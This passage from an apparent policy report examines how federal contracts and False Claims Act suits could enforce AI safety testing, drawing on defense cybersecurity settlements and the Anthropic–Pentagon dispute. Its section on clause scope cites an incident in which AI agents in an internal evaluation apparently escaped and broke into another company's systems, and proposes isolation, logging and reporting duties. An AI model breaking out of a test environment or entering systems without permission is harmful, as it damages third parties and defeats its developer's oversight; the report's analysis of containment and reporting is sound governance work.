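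The Court held unanimously that such bills can be false even if the government never labeled the licensing rules as conditions of payment. Anyone reading the billing codes would have assumed that the staff had the required qualifications, so the bills were misleading half-truths. But the Court did not decide whether every bill implies that the supplier has obeyed every rule. An invoice for "one month's license" may contain too little detail to be a half-truth about testing. A safety clause should therefore require the developer to state on each invoice which tests it ran on the version it supplied.

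The company must also have known that the claim was false, or have acted in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. An executive who signs a testing certificate without asking the testing team may be reckless. An honest mistake about what the contract required is a defense. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant believed at the time. A developer that privately thought its two-day test fell short of "appropriate testing" could not escape liability because its lawyers later found a more generous reading.

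Materiality is the hardest element to prove for safety terms. A false statement is material if it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay, a standard the Court in *Escobar* called "demanding". The government had argued that any breach was material if the contract allowed it to refuse payment. The Court rejected that theory, using the example of a hypothetical contract for health services that also required American-made staplers. Under the government's theory, a supplier that used foreign staplers would have committed fraud. A requirement can also be material without being written into the contract, as when the government orders guns and the supplier knows that they must shoot.

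Whether a skipped safety test is material to the government's decision to pay, as the False Claims Act (FCA) requires, could depend on how the agency uses the model. An agency that uses a model to summarize public comments gets working software whether or not the developer tested the model for help with biological weapons, and a court might doubt that the agency would have stopped paying had it known the test was skipped. An agency that lets a model run cyber operations has an obvious reason to care whether it attacks the wrong systems. The FCA is therefore a stronger remedy for safety terms connected to the agency's own use than for those that mainly protect the public.

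If the government pays a claim in full while knowing about the breach, the Court considers this very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. The government has a stronger case if it consistently refuses to pay over the same kind of breach.

Private people, called relators, can file False Claims Act suits on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, often much longer, while the Justice Department decides whether to take over. If the department declines, the relator can continue alone. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, relators typically receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, and they filed a record 1,297 suits that year.

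Private suits are especially useful for enforcing AI testing commitments, because an engineer inside the developer may be the only person who knows that a test didn't happen. An engineer who proves this in a suit also gets paid, which wouldn't happen if the developer had only broken a safety promise to the public. The legal status of these suits is uncertain, though. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that they violate the constitutional rules on appointing federal officers, and the person who brought the suit appealed.

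### Illustrative example: a false testing certificate

Suppose an agency pays a developer $1 million a month for a model. The contract allocates $40,000 of each payment to safety testing and requires the developer to test every new version for cyber and biological misuse before the agency uses it. Each invoice must certify that the developer ran the tests. The developer supplies a new version without testing it and sends six monthly invoices certifying that it ran the tests. An engineer then sues.

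The certificates are false, and whoever signed them knew or avoided finding out. The agency has refused payment over missing test reports before, so it can show that the term is material. The developer would then argue that the agency lost only the price of the tests, while the government would argue that it lost everything it paid, because it would not have bought an untested model. The table uses a penalty of $20,000 per invoice and a 20 percent share for the engineer.

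| | Loss is the price of the tests | Loss is the whole price |
|---|---|---|
| Government's loss over six months | $240,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Treble damages | $720,000 | $18,000,000 |
| Penalties on six invoices | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $840,000 | $18,120,000 |
| Engineer's share | $168,000 | $3,624,000 |

An agency that had used a model successfully for six months would find it hard to recover damages based on the full amount it paid. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a contractor had concealed conflicts of interest while advising a nuclear regulator. The D.C. Circuit set aside damages calculated that way because the jury should have considered the value of the work the government received.

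A contract that sets a separate, realistic price for testing gives the court a minimum loss to triple. Without that price, the developer might argue that the government lost nothing, which would leave only the penalties. Requiring certificates monthly instead of annually also creates more false claims to penalize, although the penalties are small for a large developer.

The statute also allows lower damages for companies that report themselves. A court could have reduced the damages to double the loss, or $480,000 under the smaller measure, if the developer had told the government everything it knew within 30 days of learning about the false certificate and cooperated fully. The developer would have had to come forward before any case began and before it knew of any investigation. This gives companies some reason to disclose failures, which partly addresses the worry among supporters of voluntary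 agreements that binding terms would discourage disclosure.

### Declaring a safety term material

The government can require a supplier to agree in the contract that a term is material to payment. President Trump used this device in Executive Order 14173 of January 2025, *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (White House, 2025), which targeted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. The order, as quoted in McDermott's *GSA announces new DEI certifications for Federal grant recipients*, required contractors and grant recipients to agree that their compliance with federal anti-discrimination law was material to payment under the False Claims Act, and to certify that they operated no DEI programs that violated that law.

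A federal court in Maryland blocked the certification requirement in February 2025, but an appeals court suspended that injunction three weeks later. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the appeals court has since vacated it. During the case, the administration argued that the certificate covered only conduct already illegal. A certificate that a company had run a safety test would go further if no law required the test, so the contract itself would have to define the duty.

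A second order, the White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* of 26 March 2026, contains a complete model clause. The contractor promises not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", to give the agency access to its records, and to report subcontractor violations that it knows or could reasonably know about. It also accepts that a breach may lead to termination and exclusion from future contracts, and recognizes that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act.

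An AI safety clause could use the same structure. Its final sentence might read, "The Contractor agrees that completing the tests in Attachment A is material to the Government's payment decisions." Because this is an agreement about payment rather than a certification, it might avoid the statutory limits on new certifications that apply to GSA. The March order is also good evidence that the government can introduce such terms quickly. Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Targets Federal Contractor DEI Discrimination* (2026) notes that agencies had until 25 April to put the clause into contracts and subcontracts, including subcontracts with companies that never deal directly with the government.

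The value of the materiality sentence is less certain. Under *Escobar*, the government's decision to label a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material but doesn't settle the matter. The Court worried that agencies would otherwise label every requirement this way. An agency would do better to apply the label to a few important tests and refuse to pay when a contractor skips one.

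In the first settlement of the administration's DEI campaign, IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay $17,077,043 over its compliance with anti-discrimination requirements in federal contracts (Mayer Brown, 2026). The case centered on an older contract clause (Colosimo, *DOJ's $17M IBM Settlement*), so it didn't test the new materiality language. It does show that the Justice Department will use a fraud statute to enforce a policy condition whose breach causes no obvious loss to the agency.

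### Defense cybersecurity: from self-assessment to outside certification

Defense cybersecurity is the closest existing test of whether contracts can make private companies meet a technical standard. DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the defense supplement to the FAR, requires contractors that hold sensitive defense information to provide "adequate" security. They do this by implementing NIST SP 800-171 (Mayer Brown, 2026), which lists 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in and recording what users do.

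The Pentagon gave contractors until 31 December 2017 to meet its cybersecurity requirements, but for years afterwards it mostly relied on their word that they had complied. In 2019, its inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently implement the required controls. Since late 2020, many contractors have had to score their own compliance and file the result with the department. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for most unmet requirements, depending on how serious the gap is, so a score can fall well below zero.

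Some of the scores were badly wrong. LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provided support services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors audited it in 2024 and gave it -170. The lowest possible score is -203, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant hired by the company later calculated a score of -142, and the company corrected its filing only after receiving a government subpoena.

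In these two cases, companies reported results more than 240 points too high despite a precise, numbered standard. Developers grading themselves on a vaguer safety standard would have more room for error, honest or not. Two cases can't show how many contractors inflated their scores, though, because investigators don't pursue companies at random.

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Depending on the information a company handles, it must assess itself, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, or pass a government assessment. Under the schedule in the 2025 purchasing rule, the Pentagon would begin with self-assessments in November 2025 and start requiring outside certificates widely a year later, almost nine years after the original deadline.

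CMMC has features that an AI safety program could copy. A company that scores at least 88 and meets certain essential requirements can receive a conditional certificate, with 180 days to close the remaining gaps. A senior official must affirm each year that the company still complies, which gives the government a specific statement to use in a fraud case. The company hires and pays its outside assessor, the same conflict of interest that critics see in the Accord's audits. However, the assessor must be accredited and can't certify a company it has recently advised.

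### The cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that did not meet the cybersecurity terms of their contracts. The table lists six settlements announced between March 2025 and September 2026. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* covers the oldest conduct of the six, and Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026) describes MORSECORP's years of noncompliance. Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in FCA cybersecurity enforcement for government contractors* describes the case against Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines.

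| Company | Payment | What the government alleged | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illumina | $9.8 million | Sold machines whose software had security weaknesses | Whistleblower |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | Failed to meet cybersecurity requirements from 2015 to 2021 | Whistleblower |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million | Missed required controls and reported a false score | Whistleblower |
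| Honeywell Aerospace | $2.04 million | Two networks fell short of NIST SP 800-171 | Whistleblower |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant | $1.75 million | Failed to meet requirements in an Air Force contract | The companies' own disclosure |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | Missed controls on two Navy contracts | Government audit |

Four of the six cases began with a whistleblower. LOGZONE instead involved an official audit and no insider, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* reports that the government gave Aero Turbine and its private equity owner credit for cooperating, so the incentive to confess has some effect in practice. Smaller suppliers also face enforcement. Lollar's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* describes a settlement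 of about $420,000 with Swiss Automation, a machining company accused of poorly protecting technical drawings.

A contractor can be liable for failing to meet cybersecurity requirements even if it is never hacked, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*. This is the most encouraging point for AI safety because the government wants to enforce testing duties before an accident, not only after one.

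Illumina's case is the closest parallel to one over an unsafe AI model, because it concerned weaknesses in the product rather than in the seller's own network. The government also alleged that the company lacked systems to find and fix those weaknesses. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* reports alleged sales to both defense and civilian agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. By analogy, an agency might bring a case against a developer that promised a process for finding dangerous behavior in its model but didn't have one.

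Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Honeywell paid $2,042,518.80, of which $972,628 was restitution. The total was 2.1 times the restitution, well under the treble damages that a court could have awarded on a loss of that size. The relator, who had sued on the government's behalf, received $375,823, about 18 percent of the total, and Honeywell separately paid $350,000 towards her legal costs. Honeywell admitted no liability, and the government kept its right to suspend or debar the company.

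However, the case took more than four years, from the relator's suit in March 2022 to the settlement in August 2026. The alleged noncompliance continued until the end of 2023, 21 months after she filed. The secrecy of the suit's early stages may partly explain this, but a developer could release several generations of models in that time. An FCA suit can punish a false testing certificate, but an agency that wants to stop the use of an untested model needs a contractual right to suspend it.

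The sums are also small. The six settlements and Swiss Automation's come to about $27.5 million, less than half a percent of the more than $6.8 billion in FCA settlements and judgments the Justice Department reported for fiscal year 2025. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of that year's total. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* cautions that the total includes money the government hasn't collected, such as a $1.6 billion verdict against a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that is on appeal. The FCA therefore has a much stronger record against overbilling than in enforcing technical standards.

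### How far the cybersecurity parallel goes

The cybersecurity record provides one important reason to use contracts for AI safety: the government can hold contractors financially liable for breaching a technical duty and collect money before anyone gets hurt. The record also supports requiring independent checks from the beginning. If the Pentagon had audited a few dozen contractors every year after 2017 and published the results, companies would have had more reason to report honest scores.

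The enforcement record provides little evidence that liability makes companies comply. Raytheon's alleged failures lasted about six years, and LOGZONE's continued into 2025, long after the Justice Department had announced a campaign against cyber fraud. Nobody knows how many other contractors improved their security because they feared a suit. All seven cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the missed controls were material.

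The bigger difference is that AI safety has no agreed equivalent of NIST SP 800-171. An assessor can go through that standard's 110 requirements and record which ones a company has met, but two competent evaluators could examine the same frontier model and disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. The False Claims Act punishes false statements, and a developer accused of lying about its safeguards could reasonably say it held a different opinion. An honest opinion about an unsettled technical question is hard to prove false.

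A certificate can avoid this problem by covering which tests the developer ran and what results it got, but not whether the model is safe. The sample audit clause takes the same approach to loss of control. Computer logs can show whether such a certificate is true.

A government standard for AI safety would also take work to keep current. The basic controls in NIST SP 800-171 have remained useful for years, but test questions on dangerous topics may lose their value once developers train their models on similar ones. The contract could name a public testing protocol and let CAISI update the questions, as long as the developer knows which version applies when it signs each certificate.

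### Why an agency may choose not to enforce

An agency that depends on a model may decide that losing it would be worse than going without a safety report. Even Trump's ban on Claude gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. If an office has built its daily work around a model, dropping it over a breach that has caused no visible harm would mean testing a replacement, obtaining security approval for it and retraining staff.

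This reluctance can also defeat a fraud claim. If the agency keeps paying in full after it learns about the skipped test, the developer can cite those payments under *Escobar* as evidence that testing was never material. An agency that needs the model should at least deduct the price of the test, object in writing and record why it had to continue the service. The Supreme Court treated knowing payment as strong but not conclusive evidence that a requirement is immaterial, so a good explanation might preserve the claim.

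The harsher penalties, such as debarment, are less credible when the government has few alternative suppliers. A Navy office can find another logistics company if the government debars LOGZONE, but an agency that needs a frontier model has only a handful of American developers to choose from, and excluding one gives the others more power over prices and terms.

Enforcement also requires staff who can spot a late report, understand what it should contain, and write a cure notice that will survive an appeal. In *Governance as a "Blocker"*, Tillipman warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the government's purchasing workforce just as the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires more judgment from it. The strategy treats testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. Officials who routinely waive their own tests would also find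 it harder to convince a court that a supplier's tests were material to payment.

Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act can fill some of the gaps in government enforcement. A whistleblower can sue even if the contracting officer hasn't noticed the breach, and can continue if the Justice Department declines to take the case. But the government can also intervene and ask the court to dismiss the suit. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that judges should grant such requests in all but exceptional cases. An administration that badly needed a developer's models could therefore give up its own claim and have the whistleblower's suit dismissed too.

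## The government's leverage as a customer and the reach of contract duties

Agencies may hesitate to punish a developer whose model they depend on, but developers depend much less on agencies. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this figure is more reliable than most claims about AI revenue. The share might have been larger if Trump had not already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

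### The government's share of revenue

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a spending ceiling of $200 million over two years. Actual spending may be much lower, but the table assumes that the Pentagon spent the full amount at an even rate, or $100 million a year. OpenAI's agreement was due to last about a year, so its row uses the full $200 million.

The figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the figure for the first nine months of 2026 comes from Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives the company's October run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year. The OpenAI figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Auditors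 must check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but interim figures and run rates are normally unaudited.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Most the Pentagon would have paid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | $100 million | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 (unaudited) | $33.2 billion | $75 million | 0.23% |
| Anthropic, run rate on 31 October 2026 (unaudited) | $81 billion | $100 million | 0.12% |
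| OpenAI, run rate in autumn 2026 (unaudited) | About $50 billion | $200 million | 0.4% |

Axios put OpenAI's run rate much higher, at nearly $70 billion, which would reduce the last share to about 0.3 percent. Either way, the Pentagon is a minor customer. It was a more important customer for Anthropic when the two signed a contract in July 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of that year, so a contract worth $100 million a year would have been about 4 percent of its revenue at that pace. Private sales then grew so quickly that the contract lost most of its bargaining value in sixteen months.

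Some private customers spend far more than the Pentagon. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. That is more than twenty times the most the Pentagon would have paid over the same period. A customer of that size could probably get an audit, though it has less reason than a government to worry about harm to the public.

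Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year's use of their models for $1, through GSA. Google then charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. These prices help a developer win users who may pay full price later, but they make withholding payment useless as a means of enforcement. An agency that withheld 10 percent of a $1 fee over a late audit would keep ten cents. GSA's AI clause caps the cost of removing a model at 25 percent of the order's value, or 25 cents on a $1 order. If GSA wants its financial penalties to work on promotional deals, it should set them as fixed sums or base them on the normal commercial price.

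A small customer can still get some safety terms, because a developer compares the value of the contract with the cost of the duty. If an outside audit cost $2 million, a developer that expected $100 million a year from the Pentagon would probably accept it, especially if it had already publicly promised to commission audits. A duty to delay releases is much more expensive. At a run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic earns about $6.75 billion a month. If it lost just 1.5 percent of one month's revenue to a thirty-day delay, that would be about $100 million, as much as the Pentagon would pay in a year. Purchasing power may therefore be enough to get audits, incident reports and access for testers, but probably not to make a developer hold back a model.

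### What Anthropic expected to lose

The direct payments leave out other reasons to want the government's business. Defense contractors buy AI too, classified work is hard for competitors to enter, and private customers may treat a government purchase as a sign that a product is trustworthy. Anthropic put numbers on some of these effects in March 2026, when it asked a court to block the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the main claims:

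- Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.
- It had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, much of which could disappear if defense contractors cut ties.
- It might lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other companies that depend on the department.
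- Across the whole business, the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

The last figure is many times larger than the first, so most of the threatened loss would have come from customers other than the Pentagon. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, a change that Anthropic said eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue. A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, citing the "situation" with the Pentagon. The dispute also disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total.

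Anthropic was trying to prove that it would suffer harm that money could not repair, so it had a reason to stress the worst outcomes. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer told a court at least 100 private customers had asked to pause or cancel contracts, but the company's written filing describes only inquiries from more than 100 customers who expressed fear and confusion. The written version is better evidence because an executive submitted it as testimony.

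Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic would have given the Pentagon great leverage. Judge Rita Lin explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban would have barred a company from defense contracting if it used Claude for its customer service chatbot. She found that the government's measures together "would cripple Anthropic" and blocked them.

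### What happened to its revenue

Anthropic did lose government business. GSA removed it from the schedule and ended its $1 deal, and the State Department switched its chatbot to OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. If that is accurate, the department took less than four months to move most of this work away from a supplier that commanders had reportedly come to depend on.

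But Anthropic's total revenue rose quickly. *Anthropic Doubles Revenue to Nearly $20B in a Few Months* (Small, 2026), published a few days after Hegseth's announcement, put the company's run rate at about $19 billion in early March. In April the company said its run rate was above $30 billion and that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled in less than two months, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. By the end of October the run rate had reached $81 billion, more than four times its level in March. Investors then bought shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, although one of the two designations was still in force.

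This growth does not prove that the company's forecasts were wrong. Lin's order came four weeks after the government announced the measures, so the conditions behind the forecast of lost billions did not last long. Anthropic might also have grown faster without the dispute. A company growing this quickly could lose $3 billion in sales and still report a record year. Some of the publicity also helped Anthropic. Tillipman notes that a boycott by OpenAI's users helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store.

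The growth does show that a frontier developer can lose most of its federal business and still prosper. Anthropic also knowingly gave up the Pentagon's business by refusing to drop its last two limits on military use after Hegseth had threatened it. But that refusal is weak evidence of how it would respond to safety duties. Anthropic thought the Pentagon's term would make it abandon its principles, whereas a duty to test its own models would mostly require it to do what it already says it does.

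The government's indirect leverage is now narrower than Hegseth intended. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court upheld an exclusion barring contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the Pentagon. A contractor can use Claude in its payroll office but not in software it builds for the Air Force. A developer that refused a safety clause could also lose sales for contractors' Pentagon work if the military required the clause for every model in its supply chain. This would put more revenue at stake than the Pentagon's own purchases, without penalizing anyone for unrelated business.

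The government's leverage also varies between developers. Mint reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business. An agency might therefore get more concessions from xAI than AI sales alone would suggest. But using launch contracts to obtain AI safety terms would be hard to justify legally unless the terms related to launches.

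The government has affected Anthropic more as a regulator than as a customer. The export restrictions of June 2026 led the company to disable two models for every customer, an effect that terminating a federal contract could not have had.

### What a clause covers

Even if a developer accepts a safety clause, the clause may cover only part of its activity. A narrow clause covers only the product the agency receives. A wider one also covers the developer's work for the agency, including the staff, computers and tests it uses for that work. The widest covers everything the developer does with its frontier models, whoever the customer is.

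The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of all three. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation that no government agency had asked for. No agency had deployed the agents either, and the victim was another private company. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| What the clause covers | Does it reach the break-in? | Wording that would have reached it |
|---|---|---|
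| The product delivered | No, because the agents were not part of a government system | "Covered Model includes every copy the Developer runs for any purpose, and every model derived from it." |
| Work for the agency | No, because OpenAI ran the evaluation for itself | "Work under this contract includes any evaluation whose results the Developer gives to the Government." |
| The developer's whole conduct | Yes, if it applies to testing as well as sales | "These duties apply to every frontier model the Developer trains, tests or operates, whether or not the Government buys it." |

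The wording in the first row helps only if the agents ran on a model that an agency had bought, or on a model derived from one. The contract would not cover a new model trained from scratch until the agency bought it. This gap is serious because developers test their most capable and least understood systems before anyone can buy them.

The second row would cover an internal evaluation that also served the contract. A developer might use one set of hacking tests both to guide its own research and to complete the report an agency requires. Many safety clauses would create this overlap, because they ask for evidence about what a model can do in cyberattacks. They would also encourage developers to run more of the evaluations in which agents can escape. A contract that requires hacking tests should therefore require the developer to isolate them from outside systems and have someone independent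 check the isolation before each test begins.

Only the third scope reliably covers a break-in like this one, and a clause with that scope must still impose a suitable duty. A reporting clause might read, "The Developer shall notify the Contracting Officer and CAISI within 72 hours of learning that any model it trains, tests or operates has entered a computer system without the owner's permission." This clause would not have stopped the agents, and OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only after noticing it. The clause would therefore also need to require the developer to record what agents do during tests and review the records promptly.

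Drafters must also name the right company. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement was with a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, and Google sells to agencies through Google Public Sector. A clause that binds only "the Contractor" might not cover the affiliate that trains and tests the models. The parent company should sign the safety terms itself or guarantee that its affiliates will follow them.

### Precedents for covering a whole company

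Federal purchasing rules already control some of what contractors do outside their government work. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, such as Huawei's, even if it never uses the equipment on a federal contract. Congress could similarly require agencies to buy AI only from developers that isolate their dangerous tests.

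A president might be able to turn voluntary AI safety commitments into contract duties without a new statute. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter set voluntary wage and price standards for American companies, then made compliance a condition of federal contracts worth more than $5 million. The D.C. Circuit upheld the condition in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). Federal procurement law lets the president set purchasing policy to promote "economy and efficiency", and the court thought slower inflation would reduce the government's costs. The case is a close precedent because Carter had asked companies to follow the standards before he required his suppliers to do so.

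Recent courts have interpreted the president's procurement powers more narrowly. President Joe Biden used the same procurement law to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and three federal appeals courts concluded in 2022 and 2023 that he had probably exceeded his authority. An administration that wanted to regulate a developer's internal tests would have to connect them to its own purchases. It could argue that an escaped agent might attack an agency, or that a serious accident might interrupt a service the government has paid for, but this argument would be less convincing if the agency had bought only a chatbot for drafting letters.

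A developer could avoid the legal dispute by agreeing to the wider scope in a negotiated contract, but the government would need more leverage to get that agreement. A developer gives up little by reporting incidents involving a model the agency uses, while a promise covering every unreleased model would let officials see its most valuable research in return for the same small payment.

Even the broadest contract clause cannot bind a developer that doesn't sell to the government. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and has offered its Llama models free to anyone who accepts the license. When an agency downloads such a model, no supplier owes it safety tests. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also release models that Americans can download, and they have no realistic prospect of federal sales to protect. Contract duties also wouldn't bind a developer that only did research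 and had no product.

### Evidence that purchasing conditions spread

Purchasing conditions might affect what companies do outside the contracted work. The best evidence comes from employment and construction. For decades, an executive order required large federal contractors to take affirmative action in hiring, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The duty generally covered a contractor's whole workforce, including people who never worked on a government project.

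In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, the economist Conrad Miller (2017) used workforce reports that employers filed between 1978 and 2004 to compare workplaces that became federal contractors at different times, and followed them after their contracts ended. Five years after the affirmative action rules for contractors first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller attributes this partly to employers adopting better methods of screening job applicants and continuing to use them.

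*The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Fidan Ana Kurtulus, 2016) compared contractors with other companies in a sample of more than 100,000 large firms from 1973 to 2003. Black and Native American workers gained the most. Much of the change came within four years of a firm winning a contract, and it lasted after the firm stopped being a contractor. The gains were fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, then slowed sharply. The Reagan administration's relaxed enforcement in the 1980s may explain part of the slowdown.

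Neither study used randomly assigned contracts, and a firm that seeks federal work may already be changing its hiring. Miller's use of timing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. More importantly for AI, the order covered the whole company from the start. The studies show that a broad duty can change a company and that the change can outlast the contract, but they provide little evidence about whether a narrow duty spreads to the rest of the company.

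Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) tested that more directly in *Government green procurement spillovers*. Some Californian cities had required their own new buildings, but not private ones, to meet LEED, a private standard for environmentally friendly construction. Simcoe and Toffel matched these cities with similar ones without the rule and followed both groups over time. In the cities with the rule, private developers adopted LEED more often and more local building professionals acquired LEED expertise. Cities that choose green rules may have more environmentally minded residents, and matching can't account for every such difference. But the growth in expertise offers a plausible explanation, since private clients could hire architects and builders who had learned the standard for city projects.

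AI safety duties could spread in both ways. A developer that builds a system for recording what AI agents do would save little by switching it off for private customers, so it might leave it on, much as the employers in Miller's study kept their screening methods. Government contracts could also pay to train AI auditors, who are scarce, and other customers could then hire them. But LEED gave everyone the same published standard, and AI safety has no comparable one. The affirmative action studies also cover tens of thousands of employers over decades, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each replaces its models every few months.

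Developers can build a separate version of a model for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The government's requirements changed only that product. A contract duty is more likely to spread to a developer's other products when meeting it for the government alone would be expensive. For example, a duty to protect the weights of a model that serves every customer is more likely to spread than a duty to change a filter or a policy, which the developer can do for one buyer.

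AI purchasing rules are too new for studies like these, but the Anthropic dispute offers some direct evidence. According to Axios, Microsoft told the court that technology companies would have to alter their products and contracts immediately without a temporary order blocking the designation. One Pentagon decision could therefore have changed what many other companies sell. But the removal of a supplier spreads much more easily than a safety practice. Adopting another company's testing program takes longer than dropping Claude, which a company can do in a day, and its private customers may never ask it to adopt one.

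## How long contract duties last and who can change them

A developer that signs a safety clause usually can't drop it alone, but the government often can, and the two can always agree to drop it together. The duty therefore lasts about as long as the officials in office want it to, and it may end if an election replaces them.

### How a duty ends

Under nearly every FAR contract, the government can end the contract whenever doing so is in its interest, a power called termination for convenience. The contractor is paid for the work it has done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected on the remaining work. Courts rarely interfere unless the contractor can prove bad faith. Tillipman lists this power, along with the authority to order changes, among the reasons the government is not an ordinary contracting partner. Leaving the clause out may not remove the power,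 because in the *Christian* case the court added a missing termination for convenience clause to the contract. Under an OT, the parties have to negotiate their own termination rights.

An agency that terminates a contract to end a safety duty also loses the model. A drafter can make some duties outlast the contract, for example by requiring the developer to keep its test records and report newly discovered incidents for three years after it ends.

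An administration that liked the model but disliked the tests would more likely amend the contract. The contracting officer and the company can do this at any time by signing a modification. In principle, an officer can't give up the government's rights for nothing, so the company should offer something in return, such as a lower price. But courts don't usually ask whether the government got a good bargain, so a small discount might be enough to remove an audit requirement. GSA could delete its AI clause from schedule contracts through the same mass modifications it uses to add the clause.

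If a modification changes a contract so much that it amounts to a new purchase, the agency should open it to new bids, and a competitor can file a protest if it doesn't. Suppose a developer lost a contract because it wouldn't accept thirty days of testing, and the agency dropped the testing a month after the award. If the developer found out, it would have plausible grounds for a protest.

Many duties will expire. Agencies commonly buy services for one year with options to extend for up to four more, and the government alone decides whether to extend. Anthropic's Pentagon OT was due to last two years, and GSA's $1 deals lasted one year. Short terms can also help safety, because tests written for a 2026 model may be useless by 2029 and the parties can improve them at renewal, though they could also drop them.

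A contracting officer can also waive a duty without changing the text, sometimes by neglect. In *Gresham & Co. v. United States* (1972), the government repeatedly accepted dishwashing machines without the automatic detergent dispensers that its specifications required. When officials later insisted on the dispensers, the Court of Claims held that they could no longer enforce the requirement, because the supplier could reasonably believe the government had given it up. Similarly, an agency that pays four quarterly invoices without receiving the required test reports may be unable to insist on a report for the fifth. It can often restore the duty by giving the contractor clear notice and a reasonable time to comply.

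A contract can make waivers harder to grant by requiring a senior official to sign each one, give a reason, and send a copy to CAISI. This would guard against neglect, but not against an administration that no longer wanted the tests.

### The lost conditions on federal land

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), used land as leverage instead of purchases. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites where private companies could build data centers capable of training frontier models. The companies would cover the costs, including fair market value for the land, and their leases would contain three conditions related to AI safety:

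- Tenants would follow cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards that protected, among other things, the weights of models developed or stored at the site.
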